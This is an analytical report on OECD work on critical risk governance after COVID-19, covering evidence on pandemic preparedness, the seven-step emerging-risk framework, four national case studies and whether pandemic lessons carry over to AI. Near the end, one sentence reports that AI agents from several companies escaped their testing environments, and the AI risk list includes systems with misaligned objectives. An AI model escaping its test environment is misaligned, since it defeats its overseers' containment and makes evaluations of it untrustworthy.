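Some governments have standing reviews. Greece reviews each fire season, Belgium examines what worked after every emergency, and the United Kingdom must review its main emergency law every five years. The Greek and Belgian reviews cover events frequent enough to keep a review team busy. A severe pandemic may not return for decades, so a standing review process for pandemics probably needs a legal duty or a fixed date, as in the United Kingdom.

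The OECD would like governments to set up a public body that could gather evidence, investigate causes, examine dereliction of duty and propose policy changes. People are less candid with an investigator who can blame them, a problem the OECD does not resolve. Its own chapter describes eMARS, a European database of chemical accidents, whose managers omit company names because they think a culture of blame would greatly reduce reporting. A body that both assigns blame and draws lessons would need to protect witnesses or separate the two jobs.

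On several points, fewer governments met the standard than in 2016. The OECD gives figures for both years on three of them:

| Practice | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed risk policies after a disaster | 26 of 36 (72%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Published the results of reviews | 21 of 34 (62%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Told infrastructure operators about terrorist threats | 17 of 36 (47%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

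The OECD also reports that governments consulted stakeholders less when making policy, used local risk assessments less, had less two-way communication with the public, and made slightly less use of schools to raise awareness of risk. Governments also gave less support to research on specific emerging risks and on how different risks interact, which is disappointing because the first progress report had specifically recommended more support for both.

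The declines may be smaller than they look. The two surveys had different respondents, so a few countries dropping out could account for some of the change. The 2022 question about reviews also concerned crises other than COVID-19, and only 18 governments said they had experienced one. If the 15 that held a review were among those 18, most governments that had experienced such a crisis reviewed it. The drop in publication is harder to explain in these ways.

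### Whether procedures go with better results

These findings rest on governments' own reports, and earlier answers of this kind give reason for doubt. In 2016 every respondent said that it had at least partly implemented the principle on crisis management, and slightly under half said that they had done so fully. Governments are more believable when they admit weakness, so the finding that only 7 had assessed the risk of a coronavirus deserves more confidence than the finding that 24 had arrangements for scientific advice.

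Having a pandemic plan cannot explain much of the difference between countries that did well and countries that did badly, because 24 of the 27 governments had one. Researchers have therefore tested whether preparedness helped by using scores that vary more and cover many more countries. The two best known are the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary WHO assessment of the capacities that countries need under the International Health Regulations.

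The OECD cites the largest of these studies, though for its findings on trust. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It looked separately at infections per head and the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who died. The first is mainly about stopping the virus from spreading and the second about keeping patients alive. Multiplying them gives roughly the number of deaths per head.

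The researchers first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average on factors that governments mostly could not change during a pandemic. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For the fatality ratio, they included age, income, body weight, smoking and air pollution. The researchers then tested whether the adjusted figures were associated with 12 measures of preparedness, 7 measures of health-care capacity, and 10 social and political conditions.

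None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with either outcome. But countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted each other, had fewer infections. If the relationship were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

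Later research has produced results more favourable to preparedness. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths. A country with good laboratories and death registration can therefore look worse than one that misses most of its cases. After correcting for incomplete data and for age, the researchers found that higher GHS scores went with lower death rates. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level, in 59 countries with complete monthly records.

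| Study | Outcome | Main adjustments | Result for preparedness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | Infections per head; infection-fatality ratio | Under-reporting, income, age and other background factors | No meaningful association |
| Ledesma and colleagues | COVID-19 death rates | Incomplete data, age | Higher scores, fewer deaths |
| *Structural gradients in excess mortality* | Excess mortality, 2020–24 | Comparison within advanced and emerging economies | Higher scores, fewer deaths in 2020–21 but not later; weaker within each group |

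Under-reporting cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for it, using modelled estimates of excess deaths. Their choice of outcomes may be part of the reason. If preparedness slightly reduced both infections and the fatality ratio, each effect could be too small to detect, while the combined effect on deaths per head would be larger.

Income probably matters more. Rich countries tend to have higher preparedness scores, but they also have more doctors, better housing and more jobs that people can do from home. Researchers who do not adjust for income will attribute some of the effect of those advantages to preparedness, but adjusting may remove some of the real benefit, because rich countries spend part of their wealth on laboratories and stockpiles. The 2026 study found a weaker association within economic groups, which suggests that much of the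 apparent benefit of preparedness comes from wealth.

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher GHS scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021, to −0.55. Anyone who judged the index in the summer of 2020, as several researchers did, would have concluded that preparation made no difference or did harm.

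The most relevant comparison for the Forum's members may be a study of rich countries that James, Mueller and colleagues carried out for the OECD, with data to December 2021. After adjusting for basic demographic and economic differences, they found better outcomes in countries with more health system capacity and better access to high-quality care. Countries with higher vaccination rates and higher trust on some measures also had lower excess mortality. Hospital capacity is more like the reserves that the OECD says governments failed to fund than like a written plan.

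The findings on trust only partly support the OECD's argument that governments should build trust before a crisis by publishing their risk assessments. Bollyky and colleagues found higher vaccination rates in middle- and high-income countries with more trust. But trust between people had a larger association with infections than trust in government did, and publishing risk assessments seems unlikely to change how much people trust their neighbours.

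## How the lessons were applied to AI and other emerging risks

Most governments entered 2020 with a plan for influenza and had to use it against a coronavirus. The OECD's 2024 Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks sets out a procedure for threats that, like COVID-19, do not quite fit existing plans. The OECD has since used the framework to compare four governments, and much of the related work concerns artificial intelligence. The documents only partly support the idea that COVID-19 inspired the framework, though the timing suggests it did.

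### The seven steps

The Forum's June 2022 workshop on AI and synthetic biology included a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. That November, the Forum asked risk experts which emerging risks governments should watch, how confident they were in their assessments, and how well developed the ways of coping with those risks were. According to the OECD, this framework was meant to identify what governments could begin to do about the risks as well as name them.

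The OECD sets out seven steps:

1. Identify. A government sets up ways to detect emerging risks early, such as horizon scanning and consulting experts.
2. Assess and share. Officials study each risk systematically and pass the results to everyone who would have to respond.
3. Find gaps. They judge whether existing plans, powers and resources could cope.
4. Recommend. They propose remedies and put them in order of priority.
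5. Exercise. They rehearse the risk to test their preparations and co-ordination.
6. Plan flexibly. They write strategic plans that they can adjust as the threat changes.
7. Implement. They put the measures into policy and budgets, give someone the authority to carry them out, and monitor the results.

Officials hold the exercises before they write the strategic plan, to check whether the gaps are real and the proposed remedies would work, whereas a conventional drill tests an existing plan. At the end, according to the OECD, governments bring the risk into their ordinary risk management, so the framework is meant to feed into the existing system rather than compete with it.

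### An illustration: AI used against critical infrastructure

Members took part in a horizon-scanning exercise at the Forum's 13th meeting, on 1 and 2 February 2024. The OECD records that delegates also discussed how attackers use AI to intensify risks to critical infrastructure.

In its slides in the OECD's *Breaking New Ground in the Assessment of Critical Risks* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed cyber attacks, foreign disinformation, and chemical and biological weapons as areas where AI was a significant risk factor. At the time, CISA was co-ordinating an AI risk assessment for each infrastructure sector under an October 2023 executive order. The order also had it preparing a pilot that would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in federal computer systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

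The table illustrates how a government could apply the seven steps to the risk that criminals or a hostile state use AI to attack its electricity grid. It is not an OECD plan.

| Step | What the government might do | Failure in COVID-19 that the step would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ask grid operators, cyber specialists and AI researchers which attacks AI makes cheaper or faster | Most governments had not assessed a coronavirus |
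| Assess and share | Trace how a power cut would reach water, hospitals and payments, and tell those operators | Governments mostly kept their assessments to themselves |
| Find gaps | Check who can order a shutdown, what spare parts exist, and whether staff can run the grid by hand | Stocks and monitoring systems were inadequate |
| Recommend | Rank the remedies by cost and by the harm they would prevent | Partly: few governments used cost-benefit analysis |
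| Exercise | Have ministers and operators rehearse several attacks at once, including how to get technical advice | Few governments had rehearsed obtaining scientific advice |
| Plan flexibly | Prepare for two weeks without power, whatever the cause | Provisions written with influenza in mind were less useful than general ones |
| Implement | Fund the spare parts and check each year that they exist | Requests for reserves went unfunded, and few governments tracked recommendations |

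The match is weakest at the fourth step, because governments had plenty of recommendations before and during the pandemic but acted on too few of them. A government would probably gain most from the sixth step. Hospitals need generators whether a storm or malicious software has cut the power. But general plans have limits here too. Engineers can normally trust their control systems after a storm, but after a cyber attack they may have to assume the attacker is still inside them.

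### Finding risks without reliable probabilities

The two working papers that support the framework appeared on 16 December 2024. In *Mapping emerging critical risks*, Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria used expert input to identify risks that could shape the future. They named climate change, resource shortages, geopolitical tension, cyberattacks and the misuse of AI.

Polchar set out the method in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*. It begins with horizon scanning for weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of change. Sources include patents, crowd forecasting (pooling the predictions of many people) and generative AI. Analysts then use several techniques to work out what the signals could lead to:

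- In a futures wheel, they write a change in the centre of a page, its direct consequences around it, and the consequences of those further out.
- In cross-impact analysis, they take a list of possible events and ask how each would make the others more or less likely.
- In "Risk-Worlds", they place a risk in several different imagined futures and see how it would develop in each.

Polchar aims to widen the range of possibilities that officials consider rather than predict one future. This addresses a weakness in the most common tools for anticipating critical risks. The OECD's second progress report found that they concentrate on the best-known risks. The European Commission similarly argues for foresight as a way to consider risks that traditional assessment may not cover.

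A national risk assessment normally needs a likelihood for each risk, and these methods do not provide a reliable one. Analysts can estimate the likelihood of river floods from decades of records, but for a risk that has never materialised they can only ask experts. Structured methods help with some of the problems of relying on expert judgement. In a Delphi study, for example, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, which makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate. But the experts may still agree because they have all read the same papers, and nobody can check their estimate against a record of how often the event happens.

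Experts can still estimate probabilities, and researchers ask them to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. Even if developers and governments took pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the experts put five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. These figures are useful evidence of how worried specialists are, but much less useful for deciding whether to buy spare transformers or more hospital beds.

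Summarising such judgements can also hide what a government most needs to know. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of expert judgements about AI, each expert divides 100% among five levels of harm, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The average severity is

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

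A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of anything worse also averages 2.55. It scores slightly worse on the chart's other axis, the probability of at least substantial harm, at 55% against 50%. But only the first risk could end in catastrophe, so a government should prepare for the two quite differently.

Expert judgement is more dependable on questions other than probability, such as how a failure would spread, which services depend on each other, and what nobody has prepared for. The Forum's 2022 pilot survey sensibly asked experts about their confidence and about countries' capabilities. If experts say a country has no means of coping with a risk, its government can act without knowing whether the annual probability is 1% or 5%.

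### Four governments compared

For its case studies, the OECD examined documents, sent out an online questionnaire and interviewed officials in Ireland, Israel, Korea and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It then matched each government's practices, step by step, to a maturity model with five levels:

- Nascent: the government has taken some first actions, mostly in reaction to events.
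- Progressing: it carries out some of the measures in the step.
- Established: it carries out all of them as part of its national risk management.
- Leading: it does what is generally possible at present and measures how well it works.
- Pioneering: it is also preparing for what new technology and closer co-operation with other countries and outside bodies might make possible.

Israel was rated highest, at "leading" or above in most respects. Its National Emergency Management Authority combines the assessments of several agencies into one document, which the cabinet approves and all ministries must follow. Korea has a specialised centre that uses large datasets and horizon scanning, and a committee that meets twice a year to evaluate the centre's findings.

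Ireland is strong at identifying risks. The prime minister's department assesses strategic risks every year with public consultation, and the Department of Defence assesses emergencies every three years. In the United States, each DHS agency has its own methods, and no single office is responsible for a comprehensive assessment. The OECD found that DHS manages known risks better than unprecedented ones, for which it may also lack legal authority.

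The governments differed most on exercises, while money was a problem for all of them:

| Government | Exercises for emerging risks | From risk findings to budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No regular exercises | Departments manage their own risks; the OECD found no documented indicators for checking whether they act |
| Israel | Regular, with several agencies and reviews afterwards | Ministries are accountable and have significant funds, but matching resources to recommendations is still difficult |
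| Korea | National drills now cover electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters; links to foresight are weak | Reports guide preventive investment; agencies receive reminders every six months but need not comply |
| US DHS | The OECD's comparison cites none | No direct process; findings advance when leaders take an interest |

*Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, the closing chapter of the OECD's case-study report, notes that exercises for emerging risks are "not widespread". It describes the link between identifying risks and managing them as a consistent challenge. The survey of 27 governments had found the same gap for familiar risks, so new detection methods alone are unlikely to close it. A US official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to take responsibility for a risk without funding, which could leave unfunded risks with no one responsible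 for them.

Israel has the most promising arrangement for this problem. If a new threat appears partway through the budget year, the emergency authority can make recommendations to the Ministry of Finance and support other ministries' requests. Korea's reminders are much weaker, but they have led to some changes in regulation and would be cheap to copy.

Four cases are a small sample, and one covers a single department. Much of the evidence, especially for Israel, comes from officials describing systems they help to run. The OECD accepts that it needs to study more countries before it can generalise.

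The model is also used to rate procedures, and none of the five definitions requires evidence that a government spotted a threat in time. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 surprised Israel. Warning of it was mainly the job of military intelligence, not the emergency authority, but the attack shows that a state with advanced systems for anticipating threats can still miss one. Luxembourg's high score for crisis management before COVID-19 had to be read with the same caution.

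### The AI risk list and the revised Recommendation

The case-study report includes a list of AI risks as an example of good practice in identifying threats. The Forum did not draw it up. According to the OECD (2024), its science and technology directorate created the Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023 with the Strategic Foresight Unit. The group reviewed about 250 sources and found 36 potential risks, along with 17 potential benefits. Its members rated each for importance and for how far anyone could act on it. After further discussion they settled on ten priority risks:

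- more sophisticated cyber attacks
- manipulated information and fraud, which harm public knowledge and social cohesion
- races between developers who invest too little in safety
- AI systems whose objectives do not match human preferences and values
- power concentrated in a few companies or countries
- accidents and disasters involving AI in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments and institutions that cannot keep up with the technology
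- loss of accountability when nobody can explain a system's decisions
- greater inequality or poverty, within or between countries

Only some of these risks are events that a crisis manager could rehearse. A cyber attack is one, because it has a beginning, a set of victims and a response. Slow institutions and concentrated power are conditions that could make many different crises worse, and a government would have to turn them into specific scenarios before most of the seven steps would be useful. Rating risks partly by what anyone can do about them helps a government choose policies, but it may push a serious risk down the list because nobody yet has a remedy.

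In autumn 2023, the United Kingdom's science and technology ministry set up a permanent Central AI Risk Function, where officials and AI experts keep a register of AI risks to national security, the economy and society. In principle, this covers much of the first three steps.

The 2014 Recommendation may also change. In its second progress report, the OECD suggested that a revised text could cover both the risks of emerging technologies and their benefits for risk management. In the same report, it named AI among the technological risks that governments needed to understand better.

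That revision is now under way. In its summary of the draft, the OECD lists the lessons of COVID-19 and the growing role of digital technologies among the reasons for the revision, but does not mention AI by name. The draft's five elements largely follow the 2014 principles. One heading now includes security of supply for essential goods, and another covers managing crises that nobody anticipated. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Council had adopted the new text.

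### How much of this came from COVID-19

The revision is the clearest connection, because the OECD gives the pandemic as a reason for it. In the second progress report, the OECD also discussed the pandemic's lessons explicitly and recommended more foresight and horizon scanning.

The OECD's stated link between the framework and COVID-19 is indirect. The OECD says the 13th meeting focused on anticipating crises and involving the whole of society because its report on the Recommendation had identified these as key challenges, and the evidence in that report includes the pandemic. Neither the OECD's abstract of the framework nor the agenda for the 2023 webinar mentions COVID-19. The agenda does refer to crises that arise from "underestimated features" of known risks and expose faulty planning assumptions, a description that fits the pandemic but would also fit other events, such as an unusual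 flood.

The OECD called for more attention to emerging risks in its first progress report, before COVID-19. The pandemic probably made the case easier to argue.

Most of the national reforms in the case studies have origins other than COVID-19. Korea created its risk identification centre after the 2022 crowd crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. Ireland's Defence assessment is legally based on a 2013 European Union decision on civil protection. The OECD attributes Israel's system to the country's geopolitical environment. These reforms resemble the lessons of COVID-19 because most disasters expose similar weaknesses. That gives some support to the OECD's general advice, but it is not evidence that governments learned it from the pandemic.

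### Where the comparison with pandemics holds and where it may fail

The best argument for applying the lessons to AI is that they are mainly about government. The Global Challenges Foundation, which works on global catastrophic risks, argues in *Reflections from GCF* that most such risks share the same underlying problems: ineffective governance, weak accountability and too little co-ordination between countries. A finance ministry that would not pay for masks may not pay for backup control systems either. AI could also produce a shock that crosses borders quickly, because organisations in many countries use the same few systems. Neighbouring countries might then be unable to help each other, as in 2020.

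Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) write that policymakers must either act on limited information about AI risks or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. Governments faced much the same choice over lockdowns in March 2020. The three were writing in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives their own views and not the OECD's.

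However, Régis and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the comparison. There is little historical evidence on many emerging AI risks, the models are changing rapidly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. Recent incidents in which AI agents from several companies escaped their testing environments have made this last problem more urgent.

COVID-19 was more familiar to scientists than the risks from AI are. They had studied SARS and MERS, and once they had measured how fast the new virus spread and how often it killed, they could model its course. The virus did mutate, but AI developers deliberately replace their models with improved versions, so an assessment of a model may be out of date within months.

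This difference also lets governments try to prevent the harm at its source, which they cannot do with a natural virus. They can regulate how companies develop, test and release AI systems. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most lessons of COVID-19 concern coping with an existing threat, so a government that relied on them alone could put too little effort into prevention.

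Régis and colleagues discuss a guide that three researchers developed with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila. It recommends building resilience by reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the ability to adapt. This is good advice where many different failures would have similar effects, as with the electricity grid, but it is less reassuring for harms that might be irreversible.

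The pandemic's lessons about access to information may be the hardest to apply to AI. Scientific committees in 2020 struggled to get data from hospitals, laboratories and ministries, many of which governments ran or funded. With AI, private developers hold much of the relevant evidence and know far more about their systems than officials do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's advice to arrange data sharing before an emergency therefore seems even more important for AI. Without existing legal powers or agreements, a minister would have to negotiate with the companies during the crisis.
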